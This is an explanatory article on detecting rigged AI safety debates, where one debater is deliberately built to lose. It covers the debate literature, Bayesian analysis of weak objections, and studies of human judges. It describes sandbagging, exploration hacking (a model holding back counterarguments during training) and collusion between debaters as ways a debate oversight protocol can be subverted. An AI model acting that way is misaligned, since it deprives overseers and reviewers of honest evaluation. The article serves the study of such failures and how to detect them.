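# Detecting rigged debates and other adversarial evaluations with a deliberately weak side

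## What a stacked debate is

A stacked debate is arranged so that one side will probably lose whatever the truth is. AI safety researchers use debate for evaluation and training. Two debaters, usually AI models, argue before a judge, either a person or another model, who picks the winner. If the organiser has built one debater to lose (the weak side) so that the other will win (the favoured side), the judge still reads arguments from both sides, but the verdict may carry little information about the question.

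Suppose a software company wants an outside reviewer to approve the claim that its AI coding assistant does not put security holes into customers' programs. The company has two models debate the claim and sends the transcript to the reviewer, who acts as judge. The first model cites tests on 2,000 programs that found almost no faults. The company has told the second model to raise only weak objections, so it replies that the test report is hard to follow and that 3,000 programs would have been better. It does not mention that the tests left out every program that handles passwords, although this is clear from the report it was given. The first model answers both objections, and the reviewer approves the claim. The claim may be true, but the reviewer, who never saw the instruction, has no good reason to think that a determined opponent would also have failed.

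### Debate as proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. OpenAI's plain-language account, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury, whose members know less than either expert but may still see which one has the better argument.

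The standard illustration is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a new fact. The debate ends when one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence does not end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

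### Where the proposal needs both sides to try

The full reason for an answer is a tree of all the relevant arguments, the replies to them and so on, which is too large for any judge to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, and Irving and colleagues count that path as evidence about the whole tree only if sufficiently strong adversaries chose it. They compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and make a fair guess at who is better. If one of the professionals was losing on purpose, the game would not show who is better.

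The mathematics of the proposal makes the same assumption. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on question *q* after Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Under best play, Alice wins a debate of two statements exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Bob's effort to win is what stands in for "every". Restrict him to a set *F* of feeble replies, and Alice needs only a statement that survives the replies in *F*, which a false claim may well do. If Bob gives the same empty reply *y*₀ every time, the condition shrinks to ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*₀) = 1, and Alice merely has to find something that persuades the judge. In the paper's analogy with complexity theory, that is the position of a single agent trained to satisfy a judge. The much larger class of questions that long debates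 can settle in theory (PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory) depends on optimal play by both debaters.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows how a weak side can mislead a judge who makes no mistakes. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many fall in each half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until one number remains, which the judge tests. For example, there are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims seven, with four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. If Bob wants to win, he picks the upper half and follows the false count until Alice has to claim that a number such as 9 is prime. If Bob is built to lose, he picks the lower half, where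 every count is correct. The debate might then end at 2, in which case the judge correctly confirms that 2 is prime and Alice wins with a false total.

Silence can mislead the judge in a similar way. In another of the paper's games, the debaters argue over a hidden photograph, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. A debater could expose a false statement by revealing a pixel, so one who lets a statement stand in effect admits that it is true. This inference is sound when the debater wants to win. In the company's debate, it leads the reviewer to mistake the silence about passwords for a concession.

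Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on agents "approximately matched in strength", since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Their remedy is self-play, in which one model argues both sides. This equalises ability but not aims, because the company could run two copies of one model and prompt only one of them to lose. Opposed rewards are meant to make both debaters try to win, and Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both for apparent honesty could lead them to collude.

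Later work keeps the condition. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) mentions it only in a parenthesis, describing competitive debate as debate "where both debaters are optimized to win". Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on it far more in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They argue that debate training could put an upper limit on the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, provided that the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They are concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might hold back good counterarguments that it does not want humans to know about. The weakness would then come from the model rather than from an organiser. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap in their argument.

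### Consultancy, where there is no opponent

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set-up called consultancy for comparison with debate. A judge who has not read a story must choose between two answers to a question about it. An adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, and half the time the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong one. Nobody argues for the other answer, though the judge can ask questions. The adviser gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so that the judge sees as much argument in both set-ups. Human judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates.

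*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. A similar problem arises in training, where a model trained against an AI judge alone learns to fool it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem. The 2026 paper of the same name adds that an extra turn of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Weaker judges therefore probably also lose more when the opponent is a sham.

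In a later variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so it isn't handicapped by having to argue for an answer it would not endorse. On every task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges sided with this adviser at least as often as with a debater who also chose its answer but faced an equally strong opponent. Another later variant, double consultancy, is one of the comparisons in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). It gives the judge a case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's case, so neither can rebut it.

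As the weak side's objections get feebler, the company's debate turns into a consultancy. But a judge in a consultancy knows that nobody has attacked the claim and can discount it accordingly, while the company's reviewer believes that somebody tried and failed. This difference favours the company, so results from consultancy, which has no opponent, may understate how much a sham opponent can mislead a reviewer.

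### Ways to build a side that loses

The simplest way to stack a debate is to choose a less able debater for one side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that one way to model unequal ability is to have both debaters run the same algorithm with different amounts of computing power. It predicts that a stronger debater will win even some debates in which the situation favours the weaker one. The company could create this imbalance by giving its second model less time to think. The same weakness can arise by accident. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. It found no benefit where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

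In the example, the second model was able to find the gap in the tests but held back because of the company's instruction. Deliberately performing below one's real ability is called sandbagging. The company could also produce this behaviour by rewarding the model for losing during training, and then the prompt would contain nothing suspicious.

An organiser can also stack a debate by giving a willing and able debater less information or less space than its opponent. If only the first model had received the list of test programs, the second could have argued its hardest and still never learned about the passwords. Michael and colleagues guarded against this kind of inequality by letting both debaters read the whole story and giving each up to 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotation.

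A debater can also be given a distorted version of its own position. The sensible objection to the company's claim is that the tests missed a risky class of programs. Suppose the company instead assigns its second model the view that no code written by an AI can ever be safe. Even if the model defends this view skillfully and with full effort, it will lose, and nobody will have raised the sensible objection.

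Finally, one author can write both sides, so that there is no real opponent. Experimenters sometimes do this for good reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated both sides of debates about detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical advantage. This moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards that side, and only 30% identified which side had the advantage. However, the researchers strengthened one side rather than building the other to lose.

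These methods can overlap, and a debate can also be lopsided by accident. Michael and colleagues deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round but nothing from the debaters' scores, because they feared that a debater who expected to lose would otherwise try to lose faster, perhaps by arguing worse. Penalizing the debaters too might have made one side unintentionally weak in some debates. Such debates would not be stacked, because nobody arranged the result, but they would be nearly as bad for the judge.

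### A weak side, a wrong side and a straw man

A debater with the wrong answer ought to lose, so losing badly doesn't prove that a debate was stacked. The first experiment by Irving and colleagues is a clear example. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a third program, the judge, which saw only six pixels in all. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. The liar searched as hard as its opponent before each move, and the scoring let it count the best of nine possible lies. It lost because its answer was wrong, and it would have won most of its games if it had defended the true digit. The company's second model is a weak side because it would lose with either answer.

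The weak side of a debate may also be wrong. If the coding assistant really is safe, the reviewer's verdict is correct, but only by luck. Weakness does harm when the weak side is right, and this happens even in debates that nobody has stacked. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases where the judge reached the wrong verdict.

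In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) define the straw man fallacy as inappropriately constructing or selecting weak versions of the opposition's arguments. The opponent in an honest debate can object that it never said any such thing, but in a stacked debate the opponent makes the weak arguments itself, and the favoured side can quote them word for word. This is close to what philosophers of argument call a weak man. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) explains that a weak man may describe an argument accurately and still misrepresent the state of the dispute, because better arguments exist elsewhere. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, hold that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. If the same holds for a stacked debate, the reviewer will struggle to detect it, because a person who already knew the best case against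 the coding assistant would have little need for a debate.

### The questions that follow

The reviewer judging the debate must decide whether the two poor objections in the transcript are evidence of a safe product or of a poor objector.

Someone who can see the debaters' instructions and evidence, or who can rerun the debate under other conditions, might detect stacking that can't be detected from the transcript alone.

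A debate can be stacked even when both sides are treated fairly. The reviewer may read both sides with equal care, and the company may give both models the same evidence and number of words, but one model may still have instructions to lose.

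## What a judge should conclude when one side argues badly

A weak objection can make a claim more believable. On its own, the remark that 3,000 test programs would have been better than 2,000 counts slightly against the company's claim, but the reviewer also sees that an opponent with the whole test report to search raised nothing worse. If the opponent was able and wanted to win, this is evidence that there is no serious flaw, because it would probably have found one and used it. The reviewer can't infer anything from the lack of a stronger objection if the opponent wanted to lose, since it would have kept quiet about a serious flaw anyway.

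### The calculation

Let *W* be the event that the opponent offers only weak objections. By Bayes' rule, a judge who sees *W* should multiply the odds in favour of the claim by

P(*W* | claim true) / P(*W* | claim false).

The numbers here are illustrative. The judge starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. If the claim is true, an honest opponent offers only weak objections with probability 0.9, and otherwise raises one that looks serious but isn't. If the claim is false, an honest opponent usually finds the real flaw, and offers only weak objections with probability 0.2. A rigged opponent offers only weak objections in either case.

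A judge who assumes the opponent is honest multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.82. A judge who knows that the opponent is rigged multiplies by 1 and stays at 0.5.

Suppose a wary judge gives rigging a 0.3 chance and thinks that organisers rig debates about true and false claims equally often. In 1,000 such debates, 500 would be about true claims and 500 about false ones. Among the debates about true claims, all 150 rigged ones and 315 of the 350 honest ones produce weak objections, for a total of 465. Among the debates about false claims, all 150 rigged ones but only 70 of the 350 honest ones do, for a total of 220. The claim is true in 465 of the 685 debates with weak objections, so a wary judge who sees weak objections should believe the claim with probability 0.68.

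A more skilled opponent wouldn't remove this doubt. If an honest opponent never missed a real flaw, weak objections would make the trusting judge certain of the claim, but the wary judge would reach only 0.76 because the 150 rigged debates about false claims would still count. Finding out whether the opponent was honest would change the wary judge's estimate more, from 0.68 up to 0.82 if the opponent was honest or back to 0.5 if not.

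Repeating the debate also helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the company rigs either all of its debates or none, and that an honest opponent's luck varies independently from one debate to the next. The wary judge should give the claim a 0.73 probability of being true after two debates with only weak objections, but only 0.64 after ten. Even against a true claim, an honest opponent would raise a serious-looking objection in about one debate in ten, so a long run of only weak objections begins to suggest rigging.

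### How suspicious the judge should become

Of the 685 debates with weak objections, 300 are rigged, so the wary judge should raise the probability of rigging from 0.30 to 0.44. The size of this increase depends heavily on how likely the judge thought the claim was to be true before the debate.

| Belief in the claim before the debate | Trusting judge afterwards | Wary judge afterwards | Judge who knows of the rigging | Wary judge's suspicion of rigging (0.30 before) |
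|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

A judge who doubts the claim expects an honest opponent to find serious objections, so weak ones are surprising, and rigging would explain them. A judge who already believes the claim expects weak objections even from an honest opponent, so they barely raise suspicion. Rigging is therefore least noticeable to a judge who already agrees with the favoured side. If the company is allowed to choose its reviewer, it can lower the risk of discovery by choosing one who likes the product, even if that reviewer is careful and shows no bias that an observer could fault.

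A feeble argument raises suspicion only because a rigged opponent argues feebly more often than an honest one would. If a rigged opponent imitated honest failure perfectly, the transcript would show no trace of the rigging. A reviewer could estimate the 0.9 and the 0.2 by watching an honest opponent debate claims whose truth is already known. The 0.3 is a judgment about the organiser, and a single debate provides little evidence for it.

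### If organisers rig false claims more often

So far we have assumed that rigging is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. This assumption favours the organiser, because an organiser who knows that the claim is false has more reason to rig. In the example, rigging raises the chance of a harmless transcript from 0.9 to 1 when the claim is true and from 0.2 to 1 when it is false, so the gain is eight times as large in the second case.

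Now suppose that organisers rig a tenth of debates about true claims and half of those about false ones. With 500 claims of each kind, 300 of the 1,000 debates are still rigged. Weak objections now appear in 455 debates about true claims and 300 about false ones, so the wary judge's belief should reach only 0.60 instead of 0.68. Learning that a debate was rigged is now evidence against the claim. Only 50 of the 300 rigged debates concern true claims, so a judge who learns of the rigging should fall to 0.17 instead of staying at 0.5.

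The judge now has more reason to worry about the claim, but suspicion of the opponent rises only to 0.40, instead of 0.44 as before. Most of the honest debates are now about true claims, where weak objections are normal, so an honest opponent is more likely to argue weakly than before.

If organisers never rig debates about true claims but rig more than seven in eight of the debates about false ones, weak objections count as evidence against the claim. Few reviewers will have grounds to suspect that much rigging. But because it is possible, a judge needs some idea of who arranges rigged debates, and when, to tell whether weak objections count for or against a claim.

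### Faint praise and arguments from silence

Psychologists have studied the same inference in reverse, where the weak argument is in favour of something. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) starts with a reference letter in which a mathematics teacher praises a would-be mathematics student only for his punctuality and manners. Both are good qualities, yet the letter probably lowers the reader's opinion of him, because the teacher would know whether he was good at mathematics and would have mentioned it if he was.

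This is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on how complete the source is. Harris and colleagues give the example of a railway timetable. If Oxford is not on the list, the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. A letter is less complete than a timetable, so they treat completeness as a matter of degree. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the student is good at mathematics and *n* the event that the letter does not mention the subject. The omission counts against him when

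P(*n* | *h*) < P(*n* | not *h*),

that is, when silence is less likely about a good mathematician than about a bad one. Harris and colleagues expect this of a source that knows the facts, wants to help and does not lie. If the source knows nothing, the two probabilities are about equal and the silence is uninformative.

In a test of this idea, 95 students at Cardiff University read an application from a fictional James Driver and rated whether he should get a place to study mathematics. Some then read that James was punctual and tried to look smart. Ratings fell when this came from his mathematics teacher, but did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group first read the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings a little. The teacher had already covered the important point, so these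 students had no omission to interpret.

Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the source was to stay silent if James was good at mathematics and if he wasn't. Predictions from these answers correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, with no fitted parameters. This is weaker support than it looks, because only four of the 62 students in this analysis gave answers that predicted no effect. Nearly all of those who read the tutor's letter must therefore have given answers that predicted an effect, yet as a group they showed none. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) keeps the same explanation, an inference from missing critical evidence.

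In a debate, the hypothesis is that the claim has a serious flaw, and the evidence is the opponent's silence about one. The trusting judge in the example puts the probability of silence at 0.2 if there is a flaw and 0.9 if there is none. For an opponent built to lose, both probabilities are 1, so its silence is not evidence either way. The same was true of the tutor who hardly knew James, but this opponent looks to the judge like the teacher, because it has plainly read the report and argues fluently. A stacked debate breaks the assumption that the source wants to make its case. The source still has the relevant knowledge, and it can still be honest in the narrow sense, since the company's second model need not say anything false.

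*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes an experiment, the Stick Contest, that examined what people assume about motive. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from the judge. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may reveal one. The judge knows that one contestant wants the judge to decide that the average length is above five inches, and that the other wants the judge to decide that it is below. If the first contestant reveals a six-inch stick, the stick is longer than five inches, but the choice also suggests that the contestant had nothing longer to show.

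Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to choose, then had them act as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After weak evidence, these participants moved away from the contestant's conclusion, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1. The experiment did not control what participants expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people discount a weak argument because they think it was the best available.

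A contestant built to lose would exploit the judge's belief that each side shows its strongest evidence. With sticks of six, eight, eight, nine and nine inches, it could reveal the six. The average is eight, but a judge who expects the strongest stick would lean towards "below five". The third of participants who took weak evidence at face value would be safer here, although the same habit would make them miss useful information in an honest contest.

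*When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports the experiments closest in form to a debate. In four experiments, people heard two sides of a dispute. When the second side's case was one that people judged to be weak support on its own, hearing it often increased confidence in the first side. This was more likely when the first side's case was stronger. A judge who hears a strong argument for the favoured side and then a feeble reply could therefore end up more confident in the favoured side than if there had been no reply.

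These experiments show that many people draw the inference a rigged debate depends on, but none of them tested deliberate weakness. The participants had no reason to think that a teacher or contestant might be failing on purpose, and nobody asked them about it.

### When competition protects a naive judge

Economists have studied when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence the decision. Their models usually assume that these people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A sophisticated decision-maker may then need to hear from only one of them. For example, a seller with a good audit will show it, so buyers think less of sellers who show nothing. The best of the silent sellers then gains by showing an audit too, and this repeats until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it requires buyers who know what a seller could have shown and hold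 its absence against the seller.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between the parties can protect a decision-maker who lacks prior knowledge and strategic skill. In general it cannot, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a lawsuit, for instance, any piece of evidence helps one litigant or the other, so whoever benefits presents it, and the judge can simply believe the evidence presented.

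Milgrom and Roberts's argument is perhaps the best theoretical case for having two AI debaters before a judge who knows less than they do. Its central assumption is that the debaters have opposed interests, and a stacked debate removes that assumption. The company's two models are only nominally opposed. Both serve the same interest, so neither has a reason to mention the gap in the tests, and a reviewer who takes their arguments at face value loses the protection that Milgrom and Roberts describe.

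A more sceptical reviewer could still ask the company for results on each kind of program and treat any gap as bad news, without relying on the opponent. But the reviewer would already have to know that programs handling passwords are a category worth asking about.

### Unequal information and the burden of proof

Unravelling also fails when the judge does not know what information the parties have. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must set compensation based on what a plaintiff and a defendant submit. The arbitrator cannot tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to show.

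Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, worked out what a court should infer from silence in a similar setting. In one of their examples, a patient sues a doctor for negligence. Both have the basic evidence. Each may also have a second file, which could favour either side, and will produce it only if it helps their own case. If the file never appears, then neither party had it, or only one did and it was unfavourable to that party. The court weighs these two possibilities using the probability that each party had access to the file.

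In one of Demougin and Fluet's numerical cases, the basic evidence makes negligence 1.7 times as likely as proper care. If the doctor and patient were equally likely to have the second file, its absence changes nothing. If the patient had it with probability 0.8 and the doctor with probability 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.95 and the patient loses, because the patient would probably have produced a file that helped their case. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio rises to about 3. The burden of proof therefore tends to fall on the better-informed party. Demougin and Fluet chose their rule to encourage doctors to take care, and their court starts from even odds whatever it knows about doctors in general. A reviewer with other prior beliefs would have to combine the ratio with those beliefs.

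Stacking by withholding information fits this model well, provided that the judge knows who had access to what. If only the favoured side received the list of test programs, the judge should shift the burden to that side. Instructions to lose fit less well, because the model assumes that a party produces every helpful file it has, and a patient who secretly wanted to lose would produce none. For the court, this patient is equivalent to one with no access. Setting the patient's probability to zero in Demougin and Fluet's formula, and keeping the doctor's at 0.8, gives a ratio above 5, whereas a court that believed both parties were equally well informed and equally determined would have stayed at 1.7.

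So a judge who discovers the rigging may be able to learn from what the favoured side left out, as well as ignore the weak side. Only the favoured side had both the means and the motive to fill those gaps. If the company could easily have shown test results for programs that handle passwords, and stood to lose by leaving them out, their absence is evidence that the results are bad or don't exist.

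The condition about losing matters because, as Demougin and Fluet show, the same rules can lead to two patterns of behavior. When the court holds silence against the doctor, a doctor with good evidence produces it, so the court is right to suspect those who stay silent. When the court does not, even a careful doctor has no reason to pay to produce evidence, so the court learns little from silence and its leniency looks justified. Demougin and Fluet propose fixing the burden of proof in advance, or letting the judge announce during the hearing how the case will end if no more evidence arrives.

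In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. He finds the hearing strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof so as to learn something from an inconclusive contest. In a 1996 working paper with the same title, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. A party with half the information may therefore be much less than half as useful to the judge.

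Shin's result concerns parties who each argue in their own interest, so it gives no reason to prefer a hearing in which one party is only pretending to. A reviewer who strongly suspects such pretense may do better to investigate the product directly. Otherwise, the reviewer can use Demougin and Fluet's remedy by telling the company before the verdict that its claim will fail unless it supplies results for programs that handle passwords. The second model's effort then matters much less, but the reviewer has to think of the objection without that model's help.

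## Whether human judges notice a side that was built to lose

Judges can discount weak objections only if they suspect that the opponent may not be trying. An experiment could measure how often they suspect this. Some people would judge debates in which both sides do their best, others would judge debates in which one side has secret instructions to lose, and everyone would then say whether each debater seemed to be trying. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from debates in which experimenters strengthened one side, debaters who were weak by accident, consultancies with no opponent, and discussions in which somebody openly played a dissenter.

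### Judges who looked for bias afterwards

Liu and colleagues' study using detective stories comes closest to testing this directly. Each participant read one debate about who had committed a crime. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side to be wordier, use more jargon, rely more on a fallacy or insist more on its opening facts, and left the other side unchanged. They did not mention bias to participants until after the verdicts.

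The judges were poor at telling which debates the researchers had altered. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who read an unaltered one. The second group had only 72 people, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, a judge who began with a 0.30 probability of tampering, as in the earlier calculation, should raise it only to 0.33 after noticing bias.

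The 88 people who correctly named the altered side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Spotting a trick may weaken it, but participants were asked to name the side after giving their verdict, so those who had already voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. The 88 were also no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). The researchers had given the tricks to the true side as often as to the false one, so distrusting whichever side used them did not help participants find the answer. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the trick reliably helped.

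The participants' written explanations suggest one reason why so few noticed. Of the 242 that the researchers analysed, 155 dealt only with working out who did it, and 206 mentioned no flaw in how either side had built its arguments. People who are solving a case have little reason to ask what the debaters are trying to do. The company's reviewer would be in a similar position, focused on the coding assistant and its tests.

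An advantage that comes from how a debate is arranged may be even harder to notice. In unaltered debates, participants were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others. If the rest is an effect of speaking order, it is larger than the effect of any of the tricks.

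The study doesn't show that people would miss a side built to lose. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six AI models towards the altered side and moved none away, so the participants saw only alterations that had already swayed a model. A weak opponent might also be easier to spot than a wordy one. Finally, the participants answered a question about bias, and an opponent who leaves out the best argument need not sound biased.

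### What judges make of a weak debater

The evidence that people notice weak arguments is better. In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged disputes about science fiction stories. The judges knew that one answer was right and the other wrong, and that leaderboards gave the debaters a reason to try in either role. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, then a leading AI model, argued. Human judges decided all 413 sessions.

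| Who argued | Judges right in debate | Judges right in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When the debaters were more skilled, judges did better in debates and worse in consultancies. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing, because a skilled liar is more likely to mislead a judge when no opponent replies. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, but the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either, so the trend is tentative.

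The judges could tell that GPT-4 argued badly. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Its debates contained 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and about a third of the text it quoted was repeated.

In the consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that consultants assigned the wrong answer can reveal this by lying badly or letting slip a good argument for the other answer. An honest consultant gives no such clear signal, so the judge is left with some doubt.

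In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to ask an AI debater to summarise the whole story, since one arguing for the wrong answer may reveal the right one "because of how they are trained". Asking the debater about the other answer often worked too. Participants also advised judges to treat scarce or irrelevant quotations as a sign of dishonesty.

This advice was sensible when GPT-4 argued worse because it had the wrong answer, but it could mislead a reviewer in a stacked debate. The company's second model offers little evidence and misses the main point. A reviewer who follows the advice would notice the weakness but blame the position instead of the debater, and so conclude that the model's side of the question is false. The questionnaire that judges filled in after each session would not have revealed this mistake, because it covered evidence, clarity and engagement but not whether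 a debater was trying.

Michael and colleagues also warn that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters made mistakes, missed strong strategies or gave up too easily. They found this hard to check from the transcripts. To show that a dishonest debater could have done better, someone has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. The researchers had the full stories, so a reviewer who has only the transcript will find it even harder to say how well a losing side could have argued.

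The honest side's shortcomings were easier to see, because anyone who had read the story could point to evidence it had not used. The company's reviewer, who has seen only the parts of the test report that the two models mentioned, cannot do this.

### How an opponent lowers a judge's guard

The judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder than debates. They could not tell whether a consultant was lying outright or hiding relevant passages. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

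The worry made judges more demanding. In the feedback sessions, they advised each other to press consultants for plenty of evidence, to ask for passages from parts of the story that had not come up, and to argue the opposing case themselves and see how the consultant tried to disprove it. Human consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for human debates, and consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues think consultants needed the extra evidence because nobody had reason to trust their claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

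The judges sometimes decided debates too quickly. They had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, compared with 8% of the consultancies they got wrong. These percentages are rough because they are based on a few dozen mistakes.

The question about *The Cool War*, one of the stories, shows how much a judge can depend on hearing from an opponent. A Russian spy sells arms to some Cubans, and the judge must decide whether he wants them to take the blame for his own operation, which is the right answer, or to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater later quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge accepted a human consultant's argument for the wrong answer.

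If the honest debater had been built to lose and had kept quiet about the invoice, the judge would have had little reason to move away from the wrong answer. A judge questioning a lone consultant might have found the invoice by asking for more of the story, but a judge who thinks an opponent is already looking for such passages has less reason to ask. No one seems to have measured this effect directly, and the longer consultancies may partly reflect how hard it was to get information out of a skilled liar.

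### Evenly matched debaters

The 2023 results are old, and GPT-4 was a poor debater by later standards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent baseline for two equally able sides. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The human judges were members of the public without expertise in the subjects, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

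Among people who answered a question and then read a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change. The full study collected 507 human decisions across five set-ups, so each percentage is based on far fewer decisions.

The people who read debates started with lower accuracy than the other group, below the 50% expected from guessing. They therefore had more room to improve, and part of their gain may be a drift back towards 50%. In another set-up, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

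The experiment shows what ordinary readers gain when two able debaters oppose each other. It doesn't test whether people can detect a deliberately weak side, because the same model argued both answers and was instructed to defend them. A future study could compare rigged debates against these results.

Even in this baseline, the false side may have been somewhat weak by accident. Carro and colleagues were concerned that debaters trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position, so they required each one to keep to reasoning that fitted its assigned answer. If the debater on the false side was still reluctant to argue for a false answer, it argued below its ability, and people would score below 57.6% against a model that lied wholeheartedly.

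Judges' confidence may be a useful sign of accuracy when the sides are evenly matched and a poor one when someone has given one side an advantage, although the two studies that suggest this used very different questions. In the debates that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, people were right 61% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. If a sham opponent has the same effect, a reviewer's confidence after the company's debate is not evidence that the reviewer is right.

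When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Adding reviewers and taking a vote can cancel out individual mistakes, but it is less likely to help when every reviewer reads the same transcript and the same objection is missing from it.

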